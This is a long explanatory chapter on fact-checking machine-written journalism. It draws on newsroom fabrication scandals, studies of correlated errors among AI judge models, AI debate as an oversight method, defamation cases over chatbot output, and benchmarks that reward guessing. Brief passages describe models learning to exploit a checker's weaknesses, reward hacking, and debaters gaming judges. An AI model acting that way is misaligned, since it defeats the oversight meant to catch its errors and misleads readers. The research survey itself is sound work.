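A newsroom can audit itself with far fewer than 271 journalists. Stray suggests that someone who did not work on the stories should check a couple of them every day, chosen at random, and publish the running error rate. The choice must be random because an editor who picks stories that look doubtful will learn only about those.

Stray estimates that checking 60 of 1,000 stories a month would measure the error rate to within about ten percentage points. If about half the stories contain an error, the usual formula gives a margin of error of twelve points for one month's checks and about seven for three months' combined. Checking at this rate is enough to detect an improvement from 50% to 35% over a year, but not a change from one month to the next.

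Serious errors are much rarer, and a small sample may contain none. Suppose that 1% of a publisher's stories have a serious error. The chance that 300 randomly chosen stories all have none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An editor who checks 300 stories and finds no serious errors therefore has good reason to doubt that the true rate is 1% or more, but can't rule it out.

The same reasoning works for any sample size. If *p* is the true error rate and *n* is the number of stories checked, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. The next table applies it to an agency that publishes 2,000 stories a day.

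| Stories checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Faulty stories a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The limit depends on how many stories the editor checks and hardly at all on how many the agency publishes, which helps anyone with a large volume of machine-written text. But getting a low limit takes a lot of work. At Discover's rate for features, fully checking 300 stories of 500 words would take about 1,200 hours, a week's work for The New Yorker's thirty checkers. Getting the limit down to 0.1% would take them ten weeks. A single error in the sample raises the limit from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

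Sampling is most useful on text that a checker has already passed. In the earlier example of a million claims, the automated checker passed 907,500, of which 5,000 were false. An editor who rechecked 100 of the passed claims at random would have a 58% chance of finding no errors. That result would not establish that the checker was excellent, because by the rule of three, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate as high as 3%, or about 27,000 false claims.

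The rule also works only if whoever checks the sample catches every error. If that person catches only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. To use the rule properly, a newsroom needs to know what share of errors its best checkers miss.

### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Two people who check the same text separately can estimate how many errors it contains. Suppose that checker A finds 40 errors, checker B finds 30, and 20 of them are on both lists. B found half of the errors that A found. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, the 30 errors B found are half of all the errors in the text, so the total must be 60.

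If checker A finds 40 errors and checker B finds 30, 20 of which A also found, the total number of errors can be estimated. The estimate is A's count times B's count, divided by the number both found, which gives 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so an estimated ten got past both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

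Now suppose the lists have 25 errors in common instead of 20. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 25 = 48. The checkers found 45 different errors, so they appear to have missed only three. Greater agreement makes the text seem cleaner and the checkers more thorough.

That conclusion is right only if one checker's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other checker found it. Usually some errors are easier to find than others, and both checkers find the easy ones. Suppose the text really contains 60 errors, half in names and dates and half in descriptions and missing context, which are harder to check.

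| | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and dates | 27 | 25 | 23 | 29 | 30 |
| Descriptions and context | 13 | 5 | 2 | 33 | 30 |
| All errors in one calculation | 40 | 30 | 25 | 48 | 60 |

The checkers missed 15 errors, not three. Neither copied from the other, but both were good at dates and poor at context, so the single calculation overestimated how thorough they were. Doing the calculation separately for each kind of error gives a total of about 62, which is much closer to the true number. The estimate for the harder errors is fragile, though, because it depends on only two matches. With one match it would be 65, and with three it would be 22.

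The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on figures and B on quotations, they will find few of the same errors. False alarms also raise the estimate, because B will seldom flag a true claim that A wrongly flagged. If five of A's original 40 errors were false alarms, the estimate should have been 35 × 30 ÷ 20, or about 53, instead of 60. Somebody should therefore settle the disputed flags before calculating the estimate, though the example of Tillinghast's reporters suggests this may take some argument.

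The best pair of checkers would work from different evidence. One could compare the story with records while the other telephoned the people in it, two methods that accuracy researchers have mostly used separately. Two AI checkers are a riskier pair because language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a large overlap between the errors they find may be due only to their similarity.

Even separate calculations leave out errors that neither checker had any chance of finding. If both checkers search the web and every page wrongly gives 1931 as the year the Mill Road library opened, neither will flag the date, so the estimate will not include that error.

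## Whether a checker can catch invented material

A writer who makes something up can often make up the evidence for it too, and a checker who compares the two will find that they agree. Claas Relotius, a star reporter at the German news magazine Der Spiegel, got invented people and scenes past one of the world's largest checking departments in this way. The magazine exposed him in December 2018 and appointed a commission, which published its findings in *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). Two of its three members worked for the magazine, and Relotius declined to speak to them, but the report criticized both the editors and the checkers.

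### How Relotius got past the checkers

Relotius wrote or helped to write about 60 pieces for Der Spiegel and its website, and won about 40 prizes. He specialised in reportage, long narrative features built from scenes and close description. The checking department had about 80 staff, around 50 of whom verified articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) gives a figure of 60 for the department, but that figure dates from 2010.

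Most of these checkers worked only in their own fields, but in the section that published Relotius, one checker with a half-time assistant had handled features on any subject and from any country since 2001. Colleagues noticed that he seldom consulted the specialists and that the manuscripts he checked were unusually "white", meaning he had corrected very little.

Relotius drew the checkers towards side issues by asking for help with a minor point, then telling them there was no need to look into another because he had it from the local police. When something could not be verified or was contradictory, he said that he had seen it himself or read it in files on the spot. The magazine's rules made this easier, because they required less checking of places and atmosphere in a reportage than of facts in a news story. Columbia Journalism Review notes that the magazine's checkers also did not contact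 the people in a story. Much of a Relotius feature was therefore accepted on his word, or "on author", as The New Yorker would call it.

He also objected when the letters page wanted to print a critical letter about his article on the American football player Colin Kaepernick, and nobody overruled him. He interfered with the online publication or English translation of at least six stories, several of them about Americans who might otherwise have read them.

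Some warnings reached the magazine anyway. In November 2015 a reader emailed a list of mistakes he had found in a Relotius article by doing a simple Google search. The editor-in-chief's office forwarded the email to the editor and the head of the section, but the reader never got an answer. In 2017 a resident of Fergus Falls, Minnesota, tweeted at the magazine that its portrait of the town was fiction, and nobody noticed. Another reader sent Relotius an annotated copy of a story she suspected he had invented. He replied the next day, so graciously that she dropped her suspicion.

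Also in 2017, a crew from the magazine's television arm found a boy in Iraq whom Relotius had described. His name and prison differed from those in the story, and he was probably not the brother of the other boy in it. Relotius explained the differences away. The crew did not pursue them, partly because they assumed that the checkers had verified the story, so a weak check made good evidence easier to ignore.

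Juan Moreno, a freelancer, exposed Relotius after the two shared an assignment on the US-Mexico border in November 2018. Relotius had written about an American militiaman called Chris Jaeger, but Moreno found the man in The New York Times under the name Chris Maloof. Moreno warned the checker, who replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. The head of the section gave Moreno's evidence to Relotius, who then prepared a defence. Two weeks after Moreno first called, the magazine ran a cover story with passages by Relotius from Kiribati, a Pacific country he had never visited.

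Moreno travelled to see the militiamen at his own expense and filmed Maloof and another man, Tim Foley, saying that they did not know Relotius. Relotius answered with an email from Foley's wife, which he had altered so that it seemed to confirm a meeting. In the original, she had asked how he could describe the militia without having been there. One editor thought the altered email cast doubt on the videos. To show how easily Relotius could have faked such evidence, Moreno had a friend email the newsroom "We killed three Mexicans today" from an address one digit away from that of another supposed militiaman. The magazine eventually opened Relotius's work account and found the original email from Foley's wife, and he confessed.

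### Checking against the writer's own material

Comparing an article with the reporter's notes can catch copying errors, but not material invented in the notes themselves. If the notes say that the Mill Road library in Harwick opened in 1913 and the article says 1931, the checker will catch the slip. But if the reporter has invented a source named Margaret Doyle and typed up an interview with her, the article will match the notes. The checker can find the invention only by using evidence the reporter did not supply, such as the library's register of borrowers or a conversation with people who live on Mill Road.

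In the 1990s, Stephen Glass deceived the American magazine The New Republic in the same way. The magazine later found fabrications in 27 of his 41 articles, which he had supported with forged notes. When a Forbes reporter could find no trace of a software company in one of the stories, Glass produced a website for it and a phone number where his brother posed as an executive. Relotius set up fake email addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources. A call or an email is therefore a good check only if the checker finds the contact details independently.

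Some of Relotius's other inventions were easier to detect. When Der Spiegel rechecked his work, it found many plain factual errors that the checker had missed. The department concluded that very careful checking could have exposed the fabrications if somebody had doubted him first. Ordinary mistakes can be a sign of invention, because a reporter who gets the layout of a town wrong may never have walked through it. An editor who finds one false reference in a machine-written article has a similar reason to check all the others.

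The commission proposed several reforms:

- Every week an app picks a page number at random. The checkers ask the writer of the story on that page for notes, photographs and recordings, and for contact details of the people in it and of any driver or interpreter.
- Reporters must be able to prove that they visited the places they describe, and must keep their records for at least two years.
- Nobody may enter a story for a major prize until it has passed the same extended check.
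- Section heads or checkers look into reports of errors, instead of leaving them to the author. An ombuds office hears people who get no response.
- One story a week, also chosen at random, gets no check at all, so that writers do not come to rely on the checkers.

Picking a page instead of a story is a good choice because it favours long features. If an issue has 120 editorial pages and a feature fills six of them, the feature has a 5% chance of selection. After 14 such features, a writer is more likely than not to have faced an extended check, and after 60 the chance is 95%. The weak point is that the writer supplies the contact details, which Glass and Relotius both knew how to fake. Leaving a story unchecked would let ordinary mistakes into print. Telling writers how many errors the checkers had found in their copy might discourage carelessness with less harm to readers.

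### Deliberate deceit and fluent fabrication

Relotius knew which of his claims were false and made sure nobody looked at them. A language model in ordinary use invents a quotation because the words fit the context, and it does not steer checkers away from it. Random checks are therefore more informative about a model than about a dishonest reporter, because a model's inventions do not usually depend on when a check is due, while a reporter who expects an extended check on one story can report that one honestly and invent the next.

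In other respects the model is harder to deal with than a reporter. The threat of dismissal may restrain a reporter but not a program. If an editor asks for a source, the model may invent a plausible reference as easily as it invented the claim, which has the same effect as forged notes. Its inventions can also be too ordinary to raise suspicion. Relotius's editor later recalled that the beginning of one story had seemed too perfect, but a wrong opening date for a library would not stand out in that way.

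The difference shrinks if a developer trains a model to pass a checker. Training then rewards any invention the checker misses, so the model can learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive.

### Invented quotations and invented authors

Steve Rosenbaum at first admitted to "a handful" of bad quotations in his 2026 book *The Future of Truth*. His later account, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), puts the number at 26. The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders had challenged citations. The obvious inventions, such as dead links and quotations without a source, were easy to find, but some of the errors that read smoothly survived.

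Rosenbaum says AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been accurate in the first draft and wrong in the last, so somebody needed to compare each quotation in the final proofs with the recording or publication it came from. A message to the technology journalist Kara Swisher would have exposed another false quotation, since she had never said the words the book attributed to her. Rosenbaum has now confirmed a correct quotation with her for the new edition.

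Nobody could call the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. Ben Mullin, a New York Times reporter, began to uncover the problem by asking Rosenbaum for the citation. An editor could have asked for a citation for every quotation before publication. Rosenbaum's article also quotes what ChatGPT answered when asked for OpenAI's position on truth. That answer is also generated text, and only OpenAI could say whether it describes the company's position.

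In 2026, the New York Times published an invented quotation in an article by its Canada bureau chief. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the quotation was an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, in words he had not used. A program that checks whether the evidence supports a statement could miss this kind of error, because a summary may be fair to the speaker's views. Exact matching against a transcript would have flagged it, and so would asking Poilievre's office for the date and place of the remark.

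In 2025, Wired and Business Insider removed articles whose author, "Margaux Blanchard", was invented. Tobitt reports that Wired discovered this when an invoice did not match the name, and that the Mississippi Free Press discovered a fake author the same way in 2026. Editors need a real identity to pay a writer, but these editors had not established one before they published.

When editors commission a new writer, they could confirm the writer's identity and contact an editor who has met the writer, using an address they found themselves. This would have stopped Blanchard, but a real person can still submit machine-written text, so the editor also needs to call the people in the article. A writer who invented them will struggle to provide anyone the editor can trace independently.

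### Whether a second model makes independent errors

A publisher may prefer to have a second AI model, perhaps from another company, check a machine-written article. The second model is most useful if the two models do not tend to be wrong about the same claims.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the models' errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

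*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In the earlier example of a million claims, 50,000 were false and the automated checker missed 10% of them. The next table adds a second checker with the same miss rate.

| Correlation between errors | Share of false claims both miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 500 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1,850 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 3,200 |
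| 1 (always the same errors) | 10.0% | 5,000 |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit. Shared errors also spoil the two-checker estimate of how many mistakes remain.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Pairs from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

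Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people taking an exam also tend to fall for the same tempting answer. The effect on checking is the same whatever the cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave the weaker ones too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula for how many independent judges a panel of *n* is equivalent to is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation. For these three it gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective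 Votes* (2026) puts a panel of nine AI judges at 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and about half of those shared mistakes involved seeing a contradiction where there was none, which in a newsroom would mostly mean false alarms.

Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, whose errors had little in common with those of the leading models. The eleven were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

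There is also evidence that leading models make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check AI systems' work against lists of requirements. On average their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. Those figures could be well above what independent checkers would produce or close to it, depending on how often the models were wrong. If overlap means the errors both models made as a share of those either made, two independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, and two that are each wrong 30% of the time by about 18%.

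A more practical test is to count the extra errors that a second model finds. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of one model's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The best pairing still missed more than 40% of the errors.

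In the closest test to newsroom work, using a different model as the reviewer added little. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave small open models 300 real claims from fact-checking organisations, with the same prepared evidence for each claim. In one procedure, two models proposed findings for and against a claim, a program checked that their quotations appeared in the evidence, and an auditing model judged each finding. When this procedure reached a verdict, it was right about 77% to 81% of the time, whichever auditor they used. Using an auditor from another company's family of models did not make the verdicts more independent of those a single model gave on the same claims.

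The smallest model judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly by itself. Replacing its verdicts with the elaborate procedure's, wherever that procedure reached a verdict, raised the total to 195. Asking the small model five times and taking the majority verdict got 196 right at a similar cost. A publisher should try simple repetition before paying for a more complicated procedure.

Gorbett and colleagues help explain why changing model families achieves so little. They estimated 15 open models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the internal activity another way, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring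 a particular pair is a much better guide than looking at who made the models.

They also suggest that a publisher can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "The library opened before 1920" and "The library opened in 1920 or later". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look the same as if both were correct, so the test can prove that a pair is unreliable but not that it is reliable.

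All the models in Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment read the same evidence, so a second model could contribute judgement but no new information. The checker of Relotius's work had seen only what Relotius chose to provide. Moreno exposed him by going to Maloof and Foley for new information.

### Debate between models

The people named in a story have their own knowledge and a reason to object. Most of the evidence against Relotius came from such people, including Foley, his wife, and a lawyer for Kaepernick. AI researchers have tried to create a similar opposition between programs. In debate, a scalable oversight method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that exposing a falsehood will be easier than defending it.

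Debate between two copies of an AI model has helped people judge claims more accurately. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two copies of the model argued opposite sides, with sources, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when one copy argued for a side chosen at random.

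The single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the person had been right. About half of these people abandoned the correct answer. An opponent gives some protection against this, but each session took about 11 minutes, more than twice the five minutes allowed per flag in the million-claim example.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain with a newer model. Their human judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. They started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic. The debate corrected many of those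 beliefs, but the judges still did only moderately better than chance.

A publisher that wants to save human time would use an AI judge, but debate has had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models, which is a better argument for mixing models than the error correlations are.

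*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies conditions under which a critic helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked much less for itself after the critic responded, treating the objection as testimony.

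Newsrooms need the same discipline. The New Yorker's checkers showed it when they compared the Church of Scientology's document with military records. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique provided almost all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. A publisher could therefore skip the full debate, ask a strong second model for its objections to an article, and have somebody test each one. However, five combinations are a small sample, and a judge cannot work through a disputed interview the way it can a logic puzzle.

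Debate may also be useful during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate makes a model less likely to earn a high score without doing the task properly. But Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A developer that trains models to win debates would need to keep checking the judge's verdicts against answers established some other way.

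Foley's objection was decisive because he knew he had never met Relotius, and debaters also lack that kind of first-hand knowledge. If an article quotes a Margaret Doyle who does not exist, one model can argue that her anger is plausible and another that "a slap in the face" is a cliché. Neither argument shows whether she is real, so a checker would still have to look for her.

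## Who bears the cost of an error

A publisher has little reason to pay for a search for Margaret Doyle unless printing an invented quotation would cost it more. Much of the harm from an error falls on other people. Suppose a full check of a 500-word story costs $125, roughly what Discover's targets for features imply, and the story has a 5% chance of containing an error that would do $10,000 of damage. If the check is sure to catch the error, it is worth $500 overall. But if readers and the people in the story bear $9,000 of the damage, the check is worth only $50 to the publisher, which will be tempted to skip it.

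Libel suits, angry subscribers, dismissals and complaints move some of the cost back to the people who decide whether to check.

### Why newsrooms check

In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts call this "actual malice". A private person usually has to prove only carelessness.

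Records of a check help the publisher in both kinds of case. McIntosh says that a thorough, good-faith effort to find the truth is a solid defence under US law if a magazine accidentally prints a damaging falsehood. A magazine that never tried to contact the person it wrote about is in a weaker position. The records can also hurt a publisher that ignores them. If a checker noted that an accusation was probably false and an editor printed it anyway, the note is evidence that the magazine had doubts.

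Libel law gives publishers no reason to check when the Mill Road library opened, because a wrong year defames no one. For facts like that, the incentive has to come from the publisher's own reputation. New Yorker subscribers get so upset when the magazine's checking fails that McIntosh infers they trust it. Wire services have customers who can compare them directly. Rodney Pinder, a former Reuters journalist, recalls in The Baron's *Accuracy and speed* (2009) that broadcasters would run a story on Reuters' word alone but wait for a second agency before using a rival's story.

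Reputation is a weaker incentive when readers can't tell careful outlets from careless ones. In a 2024 Gallup poll that McIntosh cites, 36% of Americans had no trust in the mass media and 31% had a lot. McIntosh concedes that getting the facts right does not necessarily win trust.

Reporters have more personal reasons to be careful. Their names are on their stories, and they can lose their jobs over a serious mistake, as AP's reporter did over the Poland alert. The people they write about may also complain, but newspapers correct so few errors that a complaint is less of a threat than it seems.

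### Why they sometimes don't

Being first also has commercial value. Pinder recalls that Reuters loosened its rules on repeating other outlets' market-moving reports some years before 2009, and that there had even been a debate about starting a "rumour wire". Customers notice a late alert within seconds, but a false one may take hours to come to light, and by then the agency can point to the outlet it was quoting. Pinder doubted that publishing first and checking later would protect Reuters' reputation.

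Checking looks more expensive when the text is cheap. If a reporter's work on a story costs $300, a $125 check adds about 40% to the bill. If a language model writes the story for a few cents, the check is almost the whole cost. A manager looking for savings will notice the check at once, even though it costs no more than before and the text may need it more.

Prestige can protect a writer from scrutiny, as Relotius's prizes helped protect him. An editor who questions a star writer risks an argument and possibly the loss of someone who brings the magazine attention. A language model with excellent test results could get the same deference, even though an editor who questions its work doesn't risk offending it or losing it to a competitor.

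Correcting an error is embarrassing and may lose the outlet a little trust, while a competitor that keeps quiet about a similar mistake loses nothing unless somebody notices.

### Which of these pressures reach an AI system

Few of these pressures act on a language model directly. It has no byline or job, and nobody can sue it. Its closest equivalent to an incentive is training, in which a developer adjusts the model to produce more of whatever scores highly.

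The provider has a reputation and money to lose. Business customers can compare products and leave, much as broadcasters could prefer Reuters. But the provider's mistakes are scattered across private conversations. When a newspaper misquotes Margaret Doyle, her neighbours can read it, and one of them will probably tell her. She may never find out if a chatbot attributes the same words to her in a stranger's conversation, and then she can't complain.

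A model provider faces almost the same pressures against checking as a newsroom. It competes to release models early and to answer quickly, and searching for evidence before each answer adds time and expense. When the provider warns users to verify the output, it shifts part of that time and expense to them.

The full set of newsroom incentives applies only when a person or publisher adopts the text. Under American law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as responsible for it as the person who first made it. A newspaper that prints a chatbot's accusation therefore can't defend itself by showing that it copied the accusation accurately. Whether the chatbot's provider must also pay damages is a harder legal question.

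### Defamation claims over AI output

Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought one of the earliest cases. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT produced a false statement that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false and never published it.

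In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in the company's favour without a trial. The judge gave three reasons, each sufficient to defeat the claim:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Riehl had material that contradicted it.
- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, since it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. Nor had he shown actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure.
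- **Damage.** Walters conceded that the statement had done him no actual harm, and he did not qualify for other kinds of damages.

The first and third reasons depend heavily on Riehl's scepticism. If he had believed the accusation and Walters had lost a contract over it, OpenAI would have had a weaker defence. The second reason resembles the defence that McIntosh describes, except that a magazine shows that it tried to verify the disputed statement, whereas OpenAI showed that it had tried to make its product more accurate in general. Nobody at the company had checked what ChatGPT wrote about Walters.

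In a second American case, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss a suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. He had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but he dropped that case.

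Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents and left the new questions for later. At this stage a court asks whether the plaintiff would have a case if the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone.

Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot itself. Adams would not reject this allegation before the two sides had exchanged evidence, because the court could not yet rule out that the program can examine its own programming. That is a reason to investigate, but the chatbot's statement is very weak proof, because a model can invent an answer about its origins as readily as it can invent a quotation. Google's training records would be much better evidence.

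A German court has gone further and held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). An Overview has a wider audience than Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT, and Google places it above its own search results, which makes it look more like a publisher's work.

The three decisions are compatible. The Georgia court ruled on the evidence about one reader who did not believe the output, the Delaware court decided only that a case could continue, and the German court applied a different country's law to a different product. It is still unclear whether warning users will protect a provider everywhere, or whether a person injured by a false statement will be compensated. Even if plaintiffs won many such cases, that would do little to make library dates more accurate.

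### Tests that reward a guess

If a model faces few outside pressures, the scores that developers use to train and compare models matter more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these scores encourage models to make things up. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first part of their argument explains why errors arise when a model learns from a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model that has seldom seen a particular birthday can only produce a plausible date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent birthdays at least 20% of the time after this training, even if the text contained no mistakes.

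A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", and later training ought to teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues also argue that training often fails to do this because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to let the model abstain. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

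Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about when the Harwick library opened. The usual scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each test and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" would still score 0. The table shows the same guess scored this way.

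| Threshold stated in the test | Deduction for a wrong answer | Average score of a 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 |

With this formula, a guess gains points on average only if the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. The paper gives the deduction for a 75% threshold as 2, but that appears to be a mistake, since 0.75 ÷ 0.25 is 3. A deduction of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

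The usual test counts only correct answers, which can greatly affect how models rank. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The cautious model abstains on those 400 and scores 600. The other guesses, gets 120 right and 280 wrong, and scores 720. The test ranks the guessing model first, although the cautious model made no false statements. Deducting one point for each wrong answer would reduce the guessing model's score to 440 and put the cautious model first.

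Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam. A newsroom comparison, which is not theirs, would be an editor who pays reporters for every story that proves accurate and ignores the rest. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

The argument about incentives holds for any model, including one that can search the web, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. But the paper relies on theory and a survey of benchmarks, and it does not measure how much less a model would invent if developers changed the scoring. Deducting points for wrong answers also helps only if the model can tell a 30% chance of being right from a 90% one, and the models in the experiments on human and AI checkers were often confident in their wrong answers.

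A single threshold also treats all errors alike. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the deduction should ideally reflect an error's likely harm, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the use and the user. A publisher is better placed to choose. It could set the threshold at 50% for a quiz and 99% for an accusation, then check a sample of the answers to see whether the model keeps to it.

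Human ratings, like tests, contribute to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on these ratings, and that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Using a second model to grade the answers can make the problem worse.

As far as anyone has shown, the main benchmarks have changed little. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Two months later, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* still described benchmarks as penalising abstention. None of the ten is known to have adopted the proposed thresholds.

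Researchers have instead added separate tests. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, deducts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for declining to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, so any description of one must be invented. Models respond to these much as they do to real but rare concepts, which makes the test useful for fields such as medicine and law. Kalai and colleagues expected additions like these to achieve little while developers still compete mainly on tests that reward guessing.

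### Who employs the checker, and who can overrule

A checker who depends on the writer for work has a reason to approve the text. Magazines deal with this by employing the checker themselves, so that the checker can question even a famous contributor. The checker still depends on the magazine, where an editor can overrule an objection and the checker has no separate place to publish it. This arrangement works reasonably well because an editor who ignores a good objection exposes the magazine to a lawsuit or angry letters.

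In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators new access to their internal work. The evaluators examine models and the companies' safety claims rather than articles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison with magazine checkers is an inference, but pay, access and the right to publish matter in both jobs.

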